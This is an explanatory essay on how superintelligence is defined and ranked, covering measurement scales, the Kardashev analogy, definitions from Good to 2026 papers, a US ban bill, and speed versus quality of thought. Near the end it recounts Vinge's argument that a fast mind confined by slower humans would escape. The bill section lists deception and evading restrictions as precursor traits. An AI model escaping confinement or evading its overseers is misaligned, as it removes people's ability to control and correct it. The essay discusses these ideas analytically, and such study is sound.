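# Thresholds of superintelligence and scales for ranking minds above the human level

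## What does it mean to rank one mind above another?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive domains. People who use the word disagree about which humans it must surpass and by how much. Some researchers and companies have sorted AI systems into several levels, with the top levels above human, and novelists have invented their own scales. How much these rankings mean depends on older ideas from the theory of measurement and from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

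### Intelligence, sentience and sapience

Intelligence here means success at many different mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, used the word broadly enough to cover creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. Sentience is the capacity to feel, or to have any experience at all, and it doesn't always accompany intelligence. A mouse with a broken leg presumably suffers, though it solves few problems, while hardly anyone thinks a chess program that can beat every living player feels anything when it loses. Ranking minds by intelligence therefore doesn't settle which of them are sentient. Bostrom meant to leave that question open. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote a later definition in which he declined to say whether a superintelligence would have conscious experience.

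Sapience is the human capacity for abstract reasoning, language and reflection. Most scales of higher minds take it as their zero point, but that point is ambiguous. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) described human thought as developing in stages. People first evolved the ability to handle concepts without words. For example, someone letting a door swing shut pictures the person behind, who is carrying hot coffee and pastries, and reaches back to catch the door. Later, people learned to represent concepts with symbols, so a shepherd with twenty-seven sheep could remember one number instead of what each animal looked like. Later still, they began to record symbols outside the head, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. Engelbart thought that human biology was still at the first stage and that culture had supplied the rest. Anyone who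 builds a scale starting from "the human level" therefore has to specify whether that means an unaided brain or a person with an education and writing tools.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human. Its breadth distinguishes it from machines like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do little besides play chess. Erler and Müller, following Bostrom, call such machines domain-specific superintelligences. A system is a superintelligence without that qualifier only if it is as broad as AGI and far outperforms humans.

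### Amplifying intelligence

Intelligence amplification is any process that raises the problem-solving ability of a mind, human or artificial, through tools, redesign or added hardware. Engelbart credited the term to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began by noting that intelligence tests had found very few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He thought waiting for a cleverer leader was like the Romans trying to breed stronger slaves. The steam engine eventually did the heavy work, by letting a man's small effort control a much larger supply of power from outside.

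Ashby proposed random variation as the counterpart of the coal in the analogy. On his account, solving a problem means picking the right answer from a set of candidates. Producing candidates is easy. A child doodling symbols might well write down a correct equation, but would write down a wrong one just as readily, because the child lacks selectivity. Selection can also happen in two stages, with a small selection setting off a larger one. Ashby imagined choosing between the two plumbers he knew, a choice of one bit. His secretary then had to find the chosen man's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits.

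Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, on this principle. It had four interacting boxes, each with a needle, and a controlling part that kept changing the connections until all four needles settled at the centre. The new settings came from a table of random numbers with about 300,000 combinations, and he had not worked out in advance which ones would settle the needles.

Ashby rejected the argument that a machine can never outdo its designer because it selects only what it was built to select. He answered that a medieval engineer who knew only levers and pulleys could have "proved" in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. In his textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he conceded part of this argument, because an amplifier gets its extra output from somewhere, like a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. For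 intelligence, the extra comes from chance and the environment. In a chess example from Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, a programmer who lists all the good moves gets a program no better than himself, while a program that computes more alternatives and remembers what worked can overtake him.

Ashby's amplifier can select an answer only if someone can say what a right answer would look like. The homeostat could stop because a mechanism can check for "all needles at the centre".

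Engelbart wanted to amplify people's intelligence, but he attributed the added intelligence to the whole system of a trained person with language, methods and tools. The person's native intelligence stays the same. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that his writing became slower, larger and less precise. He suggested that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and probably had different thoughts. By contrast, Erler and Müller describe a common distinction under which a calculator is a tool rather than an enhancement of the mind, because it gives its user the right answer without improving the user's mathematics. Both descriptions fit the same facts but differ over what to count as the mind.

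Engelbart also expected gains to build on one another. Better ways of handling symbols would let people form better concepts, which they could use to organise still better ways of handling symbols. He advised pursuing the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and using the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones.

### A machine that designs a better machine

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), gave the classic statement of the idea. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones than people can. If it was the best that people could design, its successor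 would be better still, and could design the next machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also responded to an objection that B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962, that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely average machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for the factor of two, and probably none was available.

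To start, the loop requires only that each machine be better at design than its maker, which is not enough to guarantee an explosion. If successive machines improved by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, on some imagined scale of ability, every machine would be better than its maker, but the total gain would never reach 20 points. Because "better than" gives only an order, an explosion requires a further assumption about the size and timing of the steps. Bostrom made such an assumption when he described a scenario in which each cycle runs faster than the one before and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours.

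### Order, distance and zero

The standard vocabulary for this difference comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by what a person can do with the numbers.

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals. Renumbering such a scale, for example from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 50, 51, loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

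An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, and "twice as much" has a meaning only on this kind of scale. Length is a ratio scale, and so is temperature measured from absolute zero. On that scale, 20°C and 10°C are about 293 and 283 kelvins, a difference of less than four per cent.

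Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that are meant to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence. Ashby noted that a workman who commands a thousand horsepower supplies about a tenth of one horsepower himself, an amplification of ten thousand. He said that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. That figure is meaningless because IQ, unlike horsepower, has no true zero. Claims that a machine is a hundred times smarter than a person are likewise meaningless until someone defines a unit and a zero for intelligence.

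Velleman and Wilkinson criticize Stevens's categories in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Stevens himself tolerated psychologists averaging ordinal scores, since the results are often useful, but he warned about the conclusions people draw when they know only the order.

### Lines on a continuum and breaks in kind

A level on a scale can mark a real change in the thing measured or just a line that somebody drew, and the number alone does not show which. Water heated at sea level from 20°C to 99°C gets hotter, but at 100°C it boils and turns to steam, which behaves quite differently. That change is in the water and happens at the same point on a Fahrenheit thermometer, where the reading is 212. Doctors often draw the line for a fever at 38°C, but a patient at 37.9°C is in much the same state as one at 38.1°C, and the line could have been set a little higher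 or lower.

Saying that a system beats 99 per cent of skilled adults sets a cutoff on a continuous scale, like the temperature that counts as a fever. The "toposophic levels" of the fictional setting Orion's Arm are supposed to mark changes in kind, as the boiling point of water does, with a different kind of thought above each level.

The best-known scale of this general shape ranks civilisations by power use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. His Type I was humanity as it then stood, Type II used the whole output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, each ten billion times the one below, and filled in the decimals between them:

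$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

Here P is power in watts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) has both sets of figures:

| Type | Kardashev's power (watts) | Sagan's power (watts) | Kardashev's figure on Sagan's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁶ | 0.66 |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁶ | 3.16 |

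The world's energy supply in 2025 averaged 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is about 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Each tenth of a point stands for a tenfold increase in power, so humanity would have to use more than five hundred times as much power to cover the remaining 0.27 and reach Type I. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) put humanity at 0.72 for 2012.

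Earth's civilisation in 1964 is a full Type I by Kardashev's definition but only 0.66 by Sagan's, because Sagan set a higher threshold for Type I. The astronomer Valentin Ivanov, quoted in *The Kardashev scale*, an article on Space.com, said that Kardashev picked comparisons that are easy to visualise. One of them, the full output of a star, is also a natural limit, since a civilisation that already uses all the light of its star must find another source to go further. Sagan's rounded threshold for Type II no longer matches that limit, because a civilisation that reached it around the Sun would be using only a quarter of the Sun's output.

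K = 0 is not a true zero either. *Starry Messages* (2010) extends the formula downwards and places a town of 10,000 people at Type 0, several thousand fleas at Type −I and a single bacterium at Type −II. Watts form a ratio scale, so one civilisation can use twice as much power as another, but K has no true zero, so a civilisation at K = 2 is not "twice as advanced" as one at K = 1.

### What a ranking of minds has to state

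Kardashev's scale ranks civilisations by power, which is measured in watts, but there is no agreed unit for ranking minds. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* credits Sharma with a "cognitive" version of the scale. This version multiplies a civilisation's power by the share of it that goes into computing and by the number of operations that current hardware performs per joule. The result is a rate of computation, so a civilisation could score very high while computing nothing of interest.

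Anyone who ranks minds has to state whether the ranking covers single minds, groups, or minds with their tools, because the order can change with the choice. Engelbart would have ranked an architect together with the architect's computer. Bostrom counted peer review and the patent system among the ways to raise collective intelligence, so a machine that outdoes any single scientist may still be less capable than the scientific community as a whole.

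A ranking of minds also needs a stated rule. I. J. Good noticed a report that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and remarked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. They would be under a rule that counts neurons. A rule that counts solved problems would rank them differently, and anyone using it would still have to specify which problems count and how much weight each one gets.

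A rule for ranking minds also needs someone who can apply it. Unlike an astronomer estimating the power of a star, an examiner ranking minds can be limited by their own ability. People can often check a proof they could not have found, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game. But telling excellent strategic advice from merely good advice may take someone who could give excellent advice themselves. If only the minds at the top of a scale can tell its upper levels apart, the scale may still be correct, but humans cannot use it to place minds at those levels.

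## Where do definitions of superintelligence set the bar?

A definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans the system must beat (the comparison class), which tasks count, how large the lead must be, and how much time and which tools each side may use. Most definitions specify only one or two of these, so two people who agree about everything a machine can do may still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

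### The best human in every field

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must surpass the best person in each activity, such as the best chess player at chess and the best poet at poetry. No person has ever been that good at everything, so the bar is higher than the cleverest individual who ever lived. Good did not specify how far the machine must surpass people or set a time limit.

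Good's loop of self-improvement needs only a lead in designing machines, so it could start with a machine whose poems were dreadful.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The word "practically" allows for exceptions, but a machine that was brilliant at physics and unable to tell when it had offended someone would probably not qualify.

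Bostrom reworded the definition of superintelligence several times. His 2009 essay required a very large lead over the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The later wording doesn't mention the best brains, so read literally, it would include a machine that was far ahead of ordinary people but only level with the best specialists. Bostrom probably did not mean to lower the bar.

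In 1998 Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book, however, allowed for a collective form of superintelligence made of many smaller minds.

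Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) lists a human brain with extra circuitry among the possible superintelligences. A person with a powerful enough implant would therefore be a candidate, and the "best human brains" that set the bar are presumably brains without implants. It is unclear whether those brains may use notebooks and computers, which Engelbart would have counted as part of the thinker.

### A person and a mouse

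The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined three thresholds in *The Singularity* so that he could set out Good's argument as premises and a conclusion. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The whole range of human ability above the average lies between the thresholds for AI and AI+.

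Chalmers specified the size of the margin, which Good and Bostrom had not done. His AI++ is at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. This margin is meaningful only on a suitable scale. Suppose a test gave a mouse 1 point and the cleverest human 100. AI++ would start at 199 points if "as far above" refers to a difference, and at 10,000 if it refers to a ratio. On an ordinal scale, which only ranks minds in order, neither figure would mean anything, and nobody could tell AI++ from AI+, which only has to exceed the cleverest human. Chalmers acknowledged that some people deny that intelligence is a single measurable property, but for the sake of argument he assumed a measure that gives every system a value.

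He also assumed that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, so a copy of Einstein's mind running a thousand times faster would be exactly as intelligent as Einstein. He measured intelligence by behaviour, so a system with no inner experience could still qualify.

Chalmers's comparison with a mouse may also mislead, because people tend to picture a difference in kind as well as a large distance. A mouse could not learn algebra even in a thousand years. But his definition depends only on how far apart the minds are, so a very large lead in ordinary human skills would satisfy it.

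### Twenty thousand experts with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares superintelligence with an organisation rather than an individual. It defines AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not count as ASI because each is superhuman at only one job.

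Genewein and colleagues chose to compare AI with groups of people because a single AI system can run as millions of copies at once. If it beats one person, it is hard to tell whether it won because of the ability of each copy or the number of copies.

Under their definition, an ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) of 2010. It must also do so faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more.

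With 20,000 experts, the human side puts in

$$20{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000 \text{ expert-years},$$

or 5,000 careers of forty years each. The ASI has to produce a better result in about one year. Genewein and colleagues compare the size of such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Bostrom had refused to count such bodies as superintelligences, and in this definition they have become the standard to beat.

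The idealised group represents the best that well-coordinated people, recruited from all of humanity, could achieve. If one gifted person would do better alone, the threshold is that person's result instead. Real organisations lose a lot of time to meetings and rivalries, and nobody has ever assembled the ideal group, so anyone applying the threshold has to estimate how well it would do.

The 2010 date addresses a problem with every definition that uses human performance as its bar. The bar rises as people's tools and education improve. In the extreme case, no machine could ever be superintelligent, because humans could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues thought this clearly contrary to the spirit of the term, so they fixed the starting technology and kept the group too small, and its decade too short, for it to build an ASI first. The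 real decade gives them some support, because AI researchers who started with 2010 technology and improved it for ten years had not built an ASI by 2020.

Because the date is fixed, the bar stays the same while people acquire better tools, including AI. A system could therefore pass the threshold and still lose to a team of people using the technology of the system's own time.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that doesn't depend on dates. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This standard can be much harder to meet than beating unaided humans. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best chess programs were already winning against unaided humans but still fell short of it, because a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone.

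They rejected this definition partly because it sets the bar higher, potentially much higher if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superhuman range. They also thought it invites the mistake of assuming that an ASI would make humans obsolete. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking to the ASI's work, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people want.

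Genewein and colleagues place a system that only equals human experts across a broad set of tasks somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They say it would arguably still be a form of superintelligence, since no human is an expert at everything. They do not try to draw finer lines. They treat intelligence as a continuum, using the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical average of success over all computable tasks.

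Numbers and speed could bring such a system close to the threshold. Twenty thousand copies, each as good as one expert and ten times as fast, would do 200,000 expert-years of work in a year. If they also coordinated slightly better than the human group, they might pass the threshold. Yet no single copy would be more intelligent than a human expert by Chalmers's standard, because he does not count speed. The definition also limits what the humans may use, but not how much computing power or money the machine may use.

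### Better than every possible team

A group can also enter a definition through the abilities of its members. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built an economic model in which firms hire people, AI systems or both. Shane Legg is also an author of *From AGI to ASI*, but the definition here is quite different. Each worker has a profile of scores, one for each productive skill and one for coordination, the ability to work well with others. Their example has two productive skills and three kinds of people:

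| Person | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Each of the three people can be plotted as a point on a chart with coding along the bottom and writing up the side. The triangle connecting the points, including its interior, is the convex hull of the three people. It contains every average profile that a team of such people could have. For example, a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in coding and 5 in writing, which is the midpoint of the longest side.

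The averages matter because the model rates a team's competence by the harmonic mean of its average skills:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

Here the two $\bar{y}$ terms are the team's average coding and writing scores. A low score in one skill lowers this kind of mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. The coder and the writer each have a competence of only 1.8 alone, but together they reach 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". An AI that scored 4 in both skills would be more than twice as competent as any of the three people alone, but less competent than the coder and the writer together.

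An AI is superintelligent on this definition if it dominates the convex hull, meaning that it beats every point in the hull on every score. An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so the AI has to beat the best person at each skill. In the example, it needs more than 9 in coding, more than 9 in writing and more than 0.97 in coordination. An AI with 6 in both productive skills would be more competent than the balanced pair, but it would not dominate the hull, because the coder would still score higher in coding. The bar is close to Good's, but he requires the machine to be "far" better, whereas here a lead of a tenth of a point on every score is enough.

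"Supercompetent" is their word for an AI that beats every human at every productive skill, whatever its coordination. An AI with scores of 10, 10 and 0.75 is supercompetent but not superintelligent. The missing ability matters because it limits how large a team can usefully become. In the example, a team of $m$ workers with average coordination $c$ produces

$$\text{output per worker} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

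The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, and this gain levels off quickly. The last term is the loss from having more colleagues to coordinate with. When coordination $c$ is 0.75, output per worker peaks at six workers, or at seven when one coordinator joins six specialists. When $c$ is above 1, output per worker always rises with team size.

Imas and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether a superintelligence needs a coordination score above 1. Their general definition requires only that the AI dominate the hull, but their worked example adds the coordination requirement. An AI scoring 10, 10 and 0.98 would meet the general definition but not the stricter one, since its best team would have fewer than 90 copies.

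The convex-hull definition compares the profile of a single copy of an AI with the profiles of people, while Genewein and colleagues compare everything the system can do, with all its copies, against everything a group of 20,000 experts can do. A machine can therefore be superintelligent under the convex-hull definition and still produce less than seven people do. By the formula above, one copy of the AI in the example produces about 24 units of output working alone, while the best seven-person human team produces 91. Seven copies would produce about 310.

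There is evidence that AI systems can be skilled without coordinating well. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and other research from that year in which adding agents made sequential planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. Those figures describe older models, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. If that pattern holds, supercompetent AI may arrive well before AI that is superintelligent in this sense.

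In the model, coordinators lose their jobs when AI crosses the threshold, but coders and writers keep theirs in a small market that AI firms also serve. They can do so because people can be worth hiring at a low enough wage even when a machine does everything better. Imas and colleagues limit this claim to AI close to the threshold and do not consider further improvement.

### Definitions in bills and public statements

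Researchers can work with a vague threshold, but lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence need a clear one, because somebody has to decide whether a company has broken the law.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording is close to Bostrom's, but "all humans" is ambiguous. It probably means each person individually, but it could mean everyone working together, which would be a much higher bar.

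In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with the same target. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The word "match" puts the bar at what most researchers call AGI. This corresponds to Chalmers's plain "AI", two grades below what he calls superintelligence. The summary doesn't specify which humans the system has to match.

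The sponsors unveiled the bill about three weeks later, and press reports describe a higher bar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) has almost the same description but adds "across domains". Neither description includes "far" or "greatly". Both are paraphrases, so the change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" may be the reporters' and not the sponsors'.

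Under a separate test in the bill, based on danger, a system counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is different from general intelligence. A system that was superb at hacking and persuasion might meet the test even if it were hopeless at biology. Surpassing every scientist might not be enough if the system had no means of acting on its plans.

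Campaigners for a ban in the United Kingdom have also described superintelligence by its danger. One speech, quoted by Out-Law News, called it "a force so uncontrollable" that developing it in the country would endanger national security. This description doesn't set a level of intelligence, since a forest fire can also be uncontrollable, and people can switch off a chess program that beats all of them. Roll Call reported that President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", a usage that sets no threshold at all.

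The most disputed part of the American bill covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development; to get around restrictions and hack into computers; to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; to deceive humans; and to modify the system's own functions.

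The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this would outlaw AI that companies already have. It cited the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not apply that qualifier to "automate".

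A defender of the bill could reply that automating AI research means doing all of it without people. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this kind of automation "has only just begun", so under that definition present systems would not have the trait. But the sponsors have weakened this reply by saying that today's models already automate research, and the reply would not address hacking.

When Casar presented the bill, two months before Reason's article, he said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. But a ban can leave most AI alone and still cover the most capable models. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and when an interviewer asked how that would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

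Vagueness matters more here than in a research paper because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, but he opposed the plan on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

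### A system that fails one task in twenty

Suppose a company builds a system that is better than every human expert at 95 per cent of cognitive tasks and poor at the other 5 per cent. This profile is realistic, because Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they expect progress to remain uneven.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | What decides it |
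|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | No | It must far surpass people at every intellectual activity |
| Superintelligence (1998) | Unclear | Whether 95 per cent is "practically every field", and how large the lead is |
| AI+ (2010) | Probably | Its overall score would probably be above the best human's |
| AI++ (2010) | Unclear | The size of the lead |
| ASI by the expert-group threshold (2026) | Unclear | Beating experts one at a time does not establish that it beats 20,000 together |
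| "Human obsolescence" (rejected in 2026) | No | People could take over the other 5 per cent |
| Dominating the convex hull (2026) | No | One score below the best human's is enough to fail |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Unclear | Whether 95 per cent is "essentially all" |
| US bill, sponsors' summary (2026) | Yes | It exceeds humans across "a broad range" of tasks |

The figure of 95 per cent depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose a system succeeds at 95 tasks out of 100, failing only at negotiating, teaching, comforting, interviewing and managing. If those five are merged into one task called "dealing with people", the same system succeeds at 95 tasks out of 96, or 99 per cent, without having improved. Bostrom's 1998 wording is less sensitive to how tasks are grouped, because he named social skills as a field that the system has to master.

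The weak 5 per cent matters more when the rest of the work needs it. Under the harmonic mean in *Organizing Intelligence*, extended to twenty equally important skills, a system with 10 points in nineteen skills and 1 point in the last has a competence of 6.9 instead of 10. With a tenth of a point in the last skill, its competence drops to 1.7, below that of a coder who can barely write. If the tasks are independent, like translating Finnish and folding proteins, the weak skill matters much less, and the system is extraordinary at nearly everything.

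Good's loop could start before the system meets his definition of an ultraintelligent machine if designing AI systems falls within the 95 per cent and doesn't depend on the rest. The system could then build better successors, one of which might close the remaining gap. If AI design depends on one of the weak skills, such as judging which research questions are worth asking, people would have to keep supplying that skill, and the loop could run no faster than they supplied it.

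## Is a faster or larger mind a higher kind of mind?

Genewein and colleagues count both speed and numbers towards superintelligence, while Chalmers did not count speed alone. The disagreement matters because nobody knows whether enough ordinary human thinking would eventually reach everything a better mind could.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a typical human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding more minds or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and thinks much better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

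Quality is the hardest of these to define. According to the guide, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and it need not be better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explained the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

His simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain that is detailed enough to think as the brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his figures. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which would take 8.8 hours at that speed.

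The outside world would seem almost frozen to a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human. Bostrom imagined such a mind watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. The fall would actually feel closer to one hour, since a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from table height.

*Superintelligence 5* also argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A person sped up ten times would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group also has to divide the work and spend time communicating. The group may have more varied knowledge, but *Superintelligence 5* responds that a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. This seems less convincing for a sped-up human, who might keep the same blind spots even with much more time to think.

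Adding minds may bring smaller and smaller returns. In the discussion below the guide, the commenter PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, judging by four lists of advances. PhilGoetz blamed organisation, because scientists can't read most of what other scientists write. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a sheet of the material and a few wires, but later experiments needed several layers stacked almost perfectly. Copies of an AI that share what they learn might escape the problem of unread papers, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

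Bostrom thought that the three forms have different "direct reach", meaning that each is best at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For instance, an emulation might spend its thousand years designing a better mind. This assumes that a human-level mind can work out how to build a better one given enough time, and a sceptic about speed could deny that.

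### Why speed alone stalls

Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine for thinking and one for experiments that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for seedlings to grow. If the researchers think $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

| Thinking speed | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
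| 1,000,000 times | 9.9999 times |
| Infinite | 10 times |

The project still takes the year that the seedlings need, however fast the researchers think. A mind running at a million times human speed would finish its thinking in about five minutes and then wait out the rest of the year, which would feel like a million years.

The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a task. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explained the limit in terms of steps that depend on one another. One processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, the job takes ten rounds, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. But extra processors can't speed up calculating the paths of three bodies pulling on one another in this way, because each step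 needs the result of the step before.

Slow experiments therefore limit a fast mind, while steps that must be done in order limit a large group. Speed and size can each help with the other's problem. If the seedling experiments don't depend on one another, ten laboratories sharing them might finish in five weeks instead of a year.

Distance and machinery also slow down a fast mind. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, so a reply from the far side of the world takes at least 0.19 seconds. At a million times human speed, that would feel like more than two days, and a robot hand that took one second to close would seem to take eleven and a half days. Sandberg added that the world looks dim and noisy to fast sensors, because less light reaches them in each instant. A fast mind could avoid some of these delays by being very small or living in a virtual world,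 but it would still have to wait for seedlings to grow.

*Superintelligence 6* summarises the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon hold it back. How far he is right depends on the field. Pure mathematics needs almost no experiments, while a study of how a drug affects people over ten years takes ten years. How much of AI research depends on such slow processes matters a great deal to Good's loop of self-improvement.

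A mind that chose its experiments well enough to need only one in ten would shrink the fixed share in the example from a tenth to a hundredth, raising the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. That improvement comes from the quality of the mind's thinking, though speed might contribute, since a fast mind would have centuries to plan each experiment.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished faster thinking from better thinking in *Technological Singularity*. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed, and he admitted that it was hard to say exactly what it would be like.

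Vinge thought even the weak form would be impossible to confine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out over a few years, and three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the masters. But Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own. Later in the essay he suggested that any mind whose capacity never grows would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

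To show the limits of speed, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. The dog would learn more about smells, but neither more time nor more dogs would lead to an understanding of prime numbers.

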